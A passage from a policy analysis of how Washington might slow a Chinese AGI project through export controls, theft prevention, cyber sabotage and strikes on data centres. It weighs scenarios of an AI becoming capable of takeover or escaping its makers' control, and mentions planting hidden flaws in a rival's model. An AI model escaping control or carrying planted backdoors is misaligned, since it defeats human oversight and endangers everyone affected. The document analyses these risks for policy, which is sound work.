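*An anon asks the question*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's AGI efforts. The sceptic points to official projects that aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, tiny by American standards, and notes that a ministry had listed AGI alongside the metaverse. The believer replies that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives. The sceptic answers that these are mainly about applications such as healthcare and self-driving cars.

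The sceptic's point about applications may be weaker than it seems, because China is trying more than one route to AGI. Besides the large models that American labs favour, CSET lists brain-inspired designs, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the embodied approach as a different theory of how intelligence works. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* explains how giving AI real problems to solve in the city could help China move towards general AI.

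If embodied AI led to AGI, a project in a car factory could be both ordinary industrial policy and AGI research. American analysts looking for one giant training cluster might miss it. Stokes has cited China's progress in robotics as one reason a Chinese breakthrough could come as a surprise. Nobody knows whether embodied AI will lead to AGI, so analysts would struggle to judge how much attention these projects deserve.

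Beijing could also change its intentions faster than it could build new data centres. A government that wanted AI for its factories would already have many of the chips and researchers it needed to attempt AGI. Evidence that China isn't racing now is therefore a reason to be less alarmed today, but it doesn't guarantee that China won't be racing next year.

### The dispute over a red line

Several critics of MAIM argue that deterrence by sabotage will fail because there is no agreed sign of when to act. Jason Ross Arnold thinks that states cannot observe a rival's AI development well enough, and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Even if they saw the jump coming, they might have only days or weeks of warning, as David Abecassis fears.

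In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in an arms-control "dead zone". A treaty on nuclear weapons is possible partly because the technology needs special plants that inspectors can watch without seeing much else. AI has no such plants, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

A rival could also take advantage of how gradually AI develops. Delaney describes "salami-slicing", in which a country repeatedly makes small increases in its computing power and the size of its training runs. A government that accepted last month's increase would struggle to justify an attack over this month's. Delaney has American developers in mind, but Chinese ones could do the same.

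Hendrycks and Khoja treat fully autonomous AI research as the red line, but they say deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

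The power grid comparison is weaker than it looks. Americans would notice a blackout at once, so their government can leave the threshold vague and still know when somebody has crossed it. But Washington might not know when a Chinese lab had handed its research over to AI. A vague threshold for AI may help deter Beijing, but it gives Washington no guidance on when to act.

Transparency would address this more directly. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centres. If automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence to be a safe red line, inspections could also support an earlier one. But most of this would require China's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals to cooperate, but until it does, Washington would have to rely mainly on spies and satellites.

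They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal, but it gives little reason to expect the United States to stop a Chinese project, because Washington would still have trouble seeing it.

### How much time a warning would leave

Once there is clear evidence, Washington can block a rival's project only if it decides to act, and its action takes effect, before the project is capable of takeover. Suppose a Chinese project would need 24 months to get from the first clear evidence to that point at the current pace of research. If Washington took six months to decide and its action took two more to work, it would have 16 months to spare.

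If AI then made research four times as fast, the 24 months would shrink to six, and the project would finish just as the president made a decision. With these invented figures, Washington would run out of time if research became more than three times as fast. Six months is also optimistic for a decision about war. A debate as long as the one over China's bomb would be too slow even if AI didn't speed up research.

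Delaney expects a watchful rival to have time to respond, and adds that if progress is slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. This is less reassuring about loss of control, which doesn't depend on having a lead.

The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most frontier companies plan to automate their research. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. The companies know the most about what their systems can do, but outsiders cannot easily check their claims.

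The best score on the Epoch index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, with no obvious sign of a runaway process. AI Frontiers reports that even many researchers who are optimistic about AI increasingly doubt a sudden takeoff will happen. The steady trend does not rule one out, because AI could already be doing much of the work of improving AI while the remaining problems get harder, and the two effects could cancel out for a while.

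If a large speed-up comes, it will probably come to American labs first. According to ChinaTalk, the United States is ahead in automated research. Washington might then learn from American companies what the early signs look like before it had to recognise them in China. This would work only if the companies shared what they knew and Chinese labs developed in roughly the same way.

A faster race might make rivals easier to understand. Sarah Kreps, who sees the uncertain period before AGI as the most dangerous, argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage disagrees because he thinks fast competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on transparency, since a fast, secret race would leave Washington little information or time.

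Washington may not know what stage the race has reached. CNAS considers four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and finally both have it. It warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it, so a president might still be discussing how to prevent a Chinese AGI after China had built one.

### Missing a real threat or attacking a harmless project

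Washington could overlook a project that was close to takeover capability, as it failed to foresee the first Soviet bomb. It could also attack a project that posed no such danger. Demanding stronger evidence before attacking makes mistaken attacks less likely, but Washington then misses more of the real threats.

In an invented example, intelligence officers become suspicious of a foreign AI project on 1,000 occasions. The project is close to takeover capability in 50 of these cases and harmless in the other 950.

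| Evidence required | Real threats identified | Real threats missed | Harmless projects wrongly identified | Chance that an identified project is a real threat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Moderate | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Strong | 10 | 40 | 2 | 83% |

With weak evidence, Washington would find most of the real threats, but seven in ten of its targets would be harmless. It would correctly clear 90 per cent of the harmless projects, but there are so many of them that the remaining 10 per cent would outnumber the real threats it found.

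On the illustrative figures used earlier, covert sabotage was worthwhile above a 10 per cent chance that the threat was real, and an open strike was the better choice only above 60 per cent. Evidence that met any of the three standards in the table would therefore justify sabotage, but only evidence that met the strong standard would justify a strike. A government that required the strong standard for any action would miss four out of five real threats. Washington could instead start sabotage on weak evidence while it looked for the proof it would need for a strike, though waiting for that proof would use up some of the time it had left to act.

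Politics could push officials towards either mistake. According to Transformer, American technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, partly to argue for lighter regulation. The Wire China calls the story of a race to AGI between the two countries powerful but misleading. Qian thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities, and treat single examples as typical. Officials who have heard for years that China is about to win may accept weak evidence that it has won.

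Many of the people making these judgements know little about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes intelligent people in the AI industry who admit that they aren't China experts and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. He also recalls that several AI experts insisted for a long time that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", or convinced of AGI's importance. An official who accepted that view without checking it might dismiss a real warning.

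Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out now what intelligence they would need to justify action against a Chinese project, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. That could save time in a crisis. It would also force officials to decide, before an alarming report put them under pressure, which mistake they would rather risk.

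Better information is the only way to reduce both the risk of attacking a harmless project and the risk of missing a dangerous one. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This might prevent some attacks on harmless projects, because a company that followed the rules could show that its work was civilian. It would do less to expose a secret bid for dominance, since the people behind it could ignore the rules or disguise their project as civilian.

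## Export controls, theft prevention and cyber sabotage

The United States can restrict chip sales and protect American models from spies without knowing how close a Chinese project is to being able to take over, and it could justify sabotage on much weaker evidence than a missile strike would require. These are therefore the most likely ways it would block such a project, and it has used chip controls against China since 2022.

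### How a shortage of chips slows a rival

If a training run would keep 100,000 chips busy for three months, a lab with 10,000 of the same chips would need 30 months. Those numbers are roughly realistic. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* likens a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips to the clusters used for the GPT-4 generation of models, and says American labs now run systems of more than 100,000 chips.

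A lab with fewer chips can train a smaller model or look for more efficient methods, as Chinese labs have done, but finding those methods takes experiments, which also need chips. Automated AI research would make the shortage more damaging. The researchers would be copies of a model running on chips, so a lab with a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth as many researchers.

Controls on chip-making tools take longer to work than controls on chips. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS argue that withholding chips limits what China can buy today, while withholding the tools limits what it can produce for years to come. The most important tools print circuits onto silicon, and their leading supplier is the Dutch company ASML, so the United States needs its allies' help to withhold them.

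### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first set of controls on 7 October 2022, restricting advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A year later the bureau tightened the limits on China's ability to buy and make chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chip-making tools, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

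President Joe Biden's administration issued its last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could buy. President Trump's officials decided that May not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. They kept the controls on China but changed their minds about which chips to restrict. In April 2025 they began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but they cleared it for sale that summer. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

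In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more capable chip only one generation behind Nvidia's best. The government had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but from January 2026 it considered each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25 per cent tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have hoped that limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

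Few H200s reached mainland China. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers but Nvidia had delivered no chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, together about 5 per cent of the 400,000 or more that they and Alibaba had approval to buy. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

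Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200 and related chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so most of the chips in Hong Kong cannot have been part of these sales. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could pay to use them in other countries' data centres. Under the latest rule, of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote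 access to advanced SI chips*. This limit is less than a tenth of the 10,000-chip cluster described above.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule counts linked data centres as one, which makes the rule harder to avoid by splitting work between them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

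Congress may soon make the policy harder to reverse. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, by Eastland, reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in changes to the export rules, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling advanced chip-making tools to China and servicing them there. The toolmaker ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Match Act could close a large gap in the controls.

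### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. The head of Huawei Cloud said in 2024 that nobody would deny the shortage (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*). DeepSeek's chief executive called the lack of advanced chips his company's biggest challenge, and the company delayed a model in 2025 because it had too little computing power.

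In a transcript leaked in July 2026, which DeepSeek has not confirmed is genuine, the company's founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He estimates Huawei's capacity for the year at roughly 750,000 chips for all Chinese AI companies, and expects the shortage to last around three years. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips, so it went back to Nvidia's for training and used Huawei's to run finished models.

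Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse delays or get a larger allocation. But DeepSeek's return to Nvidia supports the claim that Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's, at least for training.

Smuggling has eased the shortage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that one of Nvidia's newest chip models turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Neither fact shows how many chips have been smuggled. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use software that verifies their chips' location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export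 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Renting may have mattered more than the licensed sales. One supplier was the Singapore company Megaspeed, which provides Chinese companies with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Even the lower figure is more than four times what a year of licensed sales to China would be at $2.4 billion a quarter. This is only a forecast, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips instead.

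Rented chips also give Washington an option in a crisis. It could press the host country to cut off the Chinese customer, whereas it cannot recall a chip already in Shanghai. Blocking rentals gives up that option and encourages Chinese companies to move to Huawei hardware, which Washington cannot control. The Business Times considers this shift to Huawei the best argument against the controls, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve.

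Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so the controls have not kept China away from the frontier, though they may have kept it from catching up. Nobody can measure what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited chips, but their executives' complaints suggest they would have built more.

The controls may also make war more likely. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. As long as China could buy them, it had a reason not to disrupt production by attacking Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls weaken this reason, because if China cannot have the chips, stopping production would hurt the United States more than China. They think politics will matter most in any decision about Taiwan, but that Beijing might act sooner if it feared falling permanently behind in AI.

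### What the reversals say about Washington's resolve

US chip policy offers mixed evidence on whether Washington will accept losses to hold back a Chinese AI project. This is a fairly easy test, because refusing to sell a chip involves far smaller losses than bombing a data centre.

The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. In late 2025, with White House support, Nvidia also persuaded Congress to drop a measure that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. In November 2026, Trump said he did not want to "insult China just before you get there" and suggested China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

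China can also retaliate against the controls. American industry needs gallium, germanium and antimony, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire in late November. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

Yet the administration issued that rule two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet Xi, and it has never allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips to China. Two presidents from different parties have now kept some form of the controls for four years. That is good evidence that Washington will accept moderate losses, though the timing of the rule weakens that evidence. Huang had just resigned, though only briefly, over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White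 House, thinks that controversy drove the rule. If he is right, Washington tightened its policy because of a scandal rather than a new danger from Chinese AI.

Some officials apparently thought that selling older chips was the better way to preserve the American lead, so the H200 reversal did not necessarily show a lack of resolve. They also weren't deciding whether to stop an imminent takeover. A president who believed that a particular shipment would let China dominate the world would presumably stop it.

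Still, Washington approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of powerful H200 chips to China, its main rival, when it could have blocked the sale. Few H200s are in mainland China because Beijing kept most of them out, so their small number there is not a success for American blocking.

### Theft and copying

A shortage of chips would matter less if China could steal finished American models, because copying a model's weights takes far less time than the months needed to train it. If an American lab were a year ahead, a theft would cut its lead in model quality to almost nothing. The lead would then grow again, but a spy who kept access could hold it to a few months by stealing each new model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney give this as one reason to doubt that either country will ever get far enough ahead to dominate. They think China very likely could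 steal a model today if it wanted to.

The best public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. It describes five levels of security, of which only the highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. RAND thought protecting weights against such operations would take much more investment over several years. Labs publish few details of their defences, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close they are to that level.

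Chip controls make stealing an AI model less useful, because the thief still needs chips to run and improve it. But they also make theft more tempting, because a stolen model saves the thief the computing needed to train one.

The US government mostly deals with theft after it has happened. In March 2024, for example, federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets. He had begun copying the files almost two years earlier. The Diffusion Rule would have put model weights under export control, but the Trump administration did not enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule would probably have done little against spies, because they do not apply for export licences, although it also set security conditions for some data centres.

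Distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, is easier than theft. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS describe it as a way for Chinese developers to get around the chip controls, because the American company has already paid for the computing that produced those abilities. Remler and Hayum propose measures to detect and deter distillation along the AI supply chain. An AI company can close suspicious accounts, but questions from someone carefully copying a model may look much like those from an ordinary customer.

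Outsiders can distill only models they can use. If an American lab kept its most advanced system for its own research, Chinese developers could not distill it, but a spy could still steal it. Security would therefore matter most during automated AI research, when a lab might have systems far better than anything it sells.

Washington could also block a rival by stealing its model weights. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that this narrows the gap between rivals just as sabotage does. If a Chinese lab moved ahead, copying its model might stop China from dominating without damaging anything. But theft would not help against loss of control, because it would create a second copy of a possibly uncontrollable system.

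### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of one state using malicious software to damage another's strategic programme. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have built it, though neither has officially admitted this. Stuxnet made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant break down while operators believed the machines were working normally.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly one in nine of those installed at the Iranian plant it targeted. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet had done little to slow Iran, because the plant's enrichment capacity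 grew during the attacks.

These estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. Barzashka compared Iran's production before and after the attacks, while the officials compared Iran's actual production with what they thought it would have produced without them. Iran might have expanded faster without Stuxnet, but poorly made machines and scarce materials were also holding it back. Stuxnet could have delayed Iran by anything from very little to about two years.

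Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000, twice as many as before. The 2015 nuclear agreement took roughly two-thirds of them out of service, many times the number Stuxnet had destroyed. Stuxnet may have helped by giving diplomats more time, but it could not by itself have kept Iran from a bomb.

An AI project would probably recover from some kinds of attack more easily than a uranium enrichment programme would. A broken centrifuge has to be replaced, but developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack that crashes a training run may erase only the work done since the last copy. Damage to chips or power equipment would take longer to repair, especially in a country that cannot buy replacements freely, so chip controls could make sabotage of Chinese data centres more effective.

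### Whether sabotage would work against an AI project

Stuxnet was unusual in doing so much physical damage. Michael Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers could not predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules made operations hard to organise, and there were too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

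Several problems would hamper an American cyberattack on a Chinese AI lab. A president would want to know how long the delay would last and whether the damage might spread to hospitals or banks. The few officials cleared to discuss the plan might not include anyone who understood the lab's research. If the project used many sites, the United States would also need enough skilled people to attack several of them repeatedly as China repaired the damage.

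Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three, but mainly to ease the shortage of experts, because AI systems that pursue goals with some independence can do work that used to need skilled people. The United States might then be able to attack often enough to cause a lasting delay. The country with the better AI would have the advantage for as long as its lead lasted. But China could also use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before the United States did, or to retaliate.

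Wildeford and Delaney argue that mutual sabotage would probably fail to keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has, partly because sabotage is much less certain to work than a nuclear missile. The victim can rebuild its data centres or move the training run elsewhere. An attacker that doubts its sabotage will succeed will also struggle to make a credible threat.

Their other main objection is that the victim can deter the saboteur. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to a very destructive cyberattack, so China would take a grave risk if it sabotaged American AI on a large scale. An American president would have to consider how China might respond to similar sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a country could openly commit to massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress. China could do all of this as well as the United States.

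These are good reasons to doubt that a threat of sabotage would make Beijing stop, but weaker reasons to reject sabotage as a way to gain time. A secret operation can delay a project even if it deters nobody, and it does not require a shared understanding of red lines. Delaney, writing alone, points out that AI computing is now concentrated in a few places, so it is relatively easy to sabotage. He adds that an attacker might plant hidden flaws in a model, or claim to have done so. If Beijing could no longer trust its AI with military work, the AI would be less useful for domination even if training finished on schedule.

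Doubts of this kind would do less to prevent loss of control. A sabotaged AI with a flaw its makers did not know about might be more dangerous than one that had not been sabotaged.

### Delaying a project and holding it back for good

Suppose a Chinese project is two years from takeover capability at its normal pace. Sabotage that set it back six months every year would double this to four years. To stop all progress, saboteurs would have to set it back a full year every year, which Stuxnet did not come close to doing.

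The measures are stronger in combination, and one theft could undo most of the delay gained from the others. A hypothetical project with two years of work left would need four years if chip controls halved its speed. If sabotage also stopped work for a quarter of each year, it would need five years and four months. But if spies stole an American model that saved 18 months of the work, the project could finish the remaining six months' worth in 16 months, even with the controls and sabotage still in place.

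Chip controls could keep a Chinese project from becoming capable of takeover if that required more computing than China could obtain. But the computing required would fall as methods improved. If it halved every year, a project with a tenth of the chips could match today's best American system in a little over three years. American labs would use the better methods too, so they might stay ahead and keep China from dominating. But their lead would not prevent the Chinese system from eventually becoming powerful enough to escape its makers' control.

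*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to superintelligence, points out that any policy of interruption has to assume that outsiders can detect when a project reaches some threshold of progress, and that stopping it there would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Secret sabotage is poorly suited to stopping a project at a set threshold, because saboteurs often cannot tell how much damage they have done. Chip controls, good security and occasional sabotage could plausibly delay a Chinese project by a few years if Washington applied them consistently, which it has not done with chips. Keeping the project below the threshold permanently would probably require an agreement with Beijing or a willingness to use force.

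## What bombing data centres would achieve and cost

Unlike export controls, which can only withhold chips, bombs can destroy them. But China could rebuild its data centres and fill them with new chips, so an open attack would probably delay a Chinese AI project without ending it. In 2026 a researcher whom Delaney mentored built a quantitative model and estimated that even extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

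### How the strike model works

The model measures a country's progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the methods running on it:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a better method halves the computing needed to train a given AI, every chip counts double.

The author first chose a target, such as the effective compute needed for superintelligence. He or she then estimated each country's physical compute over time from a forecast of world chip supply and data on known sites, and used a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how quickly that compute would produce better algorithms. The author then removed the compute that an attack would destroy, ran the forecast again, and measured how much later the country reached the target.

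There is little public data on individual Chinese sites, so the author relied on broader estimates that give China about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. The model lowers this share to 9 per cent by the date of the attack because it assumes Washington will by then have partly cut off China's imports, smuggling and rentals.

The attacks fall into three classes, and the smallest has two versions:

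| Attack | What it destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on chip supply | The few plants that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and chip plants together | A similar peak delay, and the attack still works later on |
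| Maximal | The same targets, then 90 per cent of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

In every class, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years at most. A delay of several years would also require hitting several dozen targets, each of which could need more than one strike because a large site may have several halls full of chips.

### Why the losses are temporary

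China could recover in three ways. The simplest is to install new chips. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total every year, to 200 units next year and 400 the year after. An attack destroys 90 units. If China still adds the 100 units it planned for the first year and the 200 for the second, it will have 110 units after one year and 310 after two. It would pass its old level within a year, and the 90-unit shortfall would matter less over time as it became a smaller share of the planned total.

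Better algorithms help in a similar way. Bombs cannot destroy methods that researchers already know, and researchers can use the surviving chips to look for new ones.

The government could also give most of the surviving chips to one project. The author assumes that it would give 90 per cent of them to the leading company, which would stop serving customers and use them all for research. Before the attack, customers take up 37 per cent of that company's compute. If the company owns 20 of the country's 100 units (an invented figure), it has 12.6 units for research. After an attack that destroys 80 per cent of all compute, 20 units remain and the company gets 18 of them, which is more than it had for research before. With these figures, the attack would have to destroy more than 86 per cent of the country's compute to reduce the compute the leading company has for research.

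In the model, concentrating compute this way almost cancels out the delay from a medium attack. Many Chinese companies and their customers would suffer badly, but the project Washington feared most would lose little time.

### The assumptions that matter most

The result depends above all on the software model. The model ties improvements in algorithms to compute because labs need chips to test ideas. It also lets AI speed up its own improvement, so no attack in the model can delay superintelligence indefinitely. If progress actually slows as the problems get harder, the surviving chips would produce fewer improvements and an attack would cause a longer delay. The delay would be shorter if Chinese researchers could learn new methods from American papers or from spies, because they would need fewer experiments of their own.

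*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* offers a separate, rough check. It estimates that an AGI company with a tenth of its usual compute for research and training would progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. At a sixth of its usual pace, a project with 12 months of work left would need 72 months if it never replaced its chips, a delay of five years. If it replaced them all after a year, it would have done two months' worth of work by then and would need ten more months, so the delay would be only ten months. Using 3.5 or 8 instead of 6 changes that by less than two months. The length of the delay therefore depends more on how quickly the project replaces its chips than on exactly how much losing them slows it.

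An attack in the next few years could delay China for longer than the model predicts, because China might rebuild more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese chips will remain expensive and behind the frontier in 2027 and 2028, and that China probably won't make large numbers of them before the early 2030s. In a war, China would also lose most of its legal chip imports. The model assumes that someone will pay for rebuilding, but private investors might refuse to fund data centres that the United States could bomb again.

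Other assumptions probably make the delay look too long. The author assumes an attack destroys a set share of the compute, but real missiles would have to get past Chinese air defences. Washington might also not know where all the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that estimates each country's chips from customs records and production data, but such records could easily omit smuggled chips. A government expecting an attack could spread its chips over more sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms and training across many locations will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for frontier AI.

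The figures for attacks on chip plants are also a poor guide to what Washington would do. They are based on destroying the plants of both SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and TSMC in Taiwan, because China obtains smuggled TSMC chips. But TSMC mainly supplies American companies, so a president might spare its plants. That would shorten the delay unless Washington could stop the smuggling by other means.

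The model covers only attacks on compute, not killing researchers or cutting off a region's electricity. Either might cause a longer delay but would also make the attack look more like general war.

### The best time to strike comes before the evidence

An attack on chip plants works best early, before most of the chips a project will need have been made. By the time an AI has shown that it is dangerous, most of those chips are probably already in data centres, so a president would have the least evidence of danger when an attack could achieve the most.

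Under the threshold rule given earlier, an attack is worthwhile if q × d × L exceeds C. An attack may never meet this threshold if it becomes less effective as evidence of the threat grows. Suppose again that the loss (L) is 100 and the cost (C) is 20. If an early attack has a 0.5 chance of averting the loss (d), but the chance that the threat is real (q) is only 0.1, the expected benefit is 5. If q later rises to 0.7 while d falls to 0.2, the expected benefit is 14. Both are below 20, so the attack is not worthwhile at either date. If the president had had the later evidence at the earlier date, the expected benefit would have been 35, enough to justify the attack.

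Better intelligence would help, but progress in AI is hard to judge from outside. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the cheap and capable models from DeepSeek with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Both surprised Americans who thought they knew how far behind their rival was.

### Retaliation by a nuclear power

Bombing China's data centres would leave its nuclear forces intact, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superior AI could disable them. China could retaliate without nuclear weapons, perhaps by firing conventional missiles at American bases in Asia, and its leaders would have good reason to avoid a nuclear exchange they could not win. But their response would also depend on what they thought the United States was trying to do. They might see an attack on one data centre, followed by an offer to talk, as limited,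 while missile strikes on several dozen sites across the mainland could look like the start of a larger war. The larger attack would gain more time but would also be more likely to cause a nuclear war.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington non-profit Project on Government Oversight, made a related objection. He said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

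### Attacks on American data centres

Commercial data centres are already targets in wartime. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar says the attack took some American "warfighting capabilities" offline and considers bombing a fairly effective way to disable AI systems.

The Gulf attacks are better evidence about interrupting a service than about stopping the development of AI. An army can be in trouble if its software fails for an hour during a battle, while an AI lab can lose weeks and still complete its training run. Iran was also already at war when it struck, so we can learn little from the attacks about whether a government would start a war over a data centre. But they make it harder to believe that China would spare American data centres after losing its own.

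China could argue that many of these sites were legitimate targets. Defense.info points out that running military and commercial work in the same building becomes a liability once the building contributes meaningfully to military activity. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes this overlap more likely because it relies on private investment in computing. An attack could also disrupt the electricity supply of people who never use AI. Grid operators warn that their networks were not designed for the sudden loss of a single very large data centre. Power stations would briefly produce more electricity than customers were using, and operators would have to restore the balance quickly to avoid a blackout.

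China is much less able than the United States to strike across an ocean, so it might prefer sabotage to missiles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot confirm such a sweeping claim about secret activity, but even a few well-placed agents could do serious damage.

American plans for deterring such attacks seem incomplete. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a significant gap in US strategy and recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state attacks American AI infrastructure. The threat of sanctions might discourage China from striking first, but it would be much less likely to stop China from retaliating after American missiles had hit Chinese cities.

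If the two countries did nothing but destroy each other's data centres, the United States would probably end up further ahead, because it has many more of them and China would struggle to reach them. China would therefore have good reason to retaliate somewhere else.

### Taiwan and the world's chip supply

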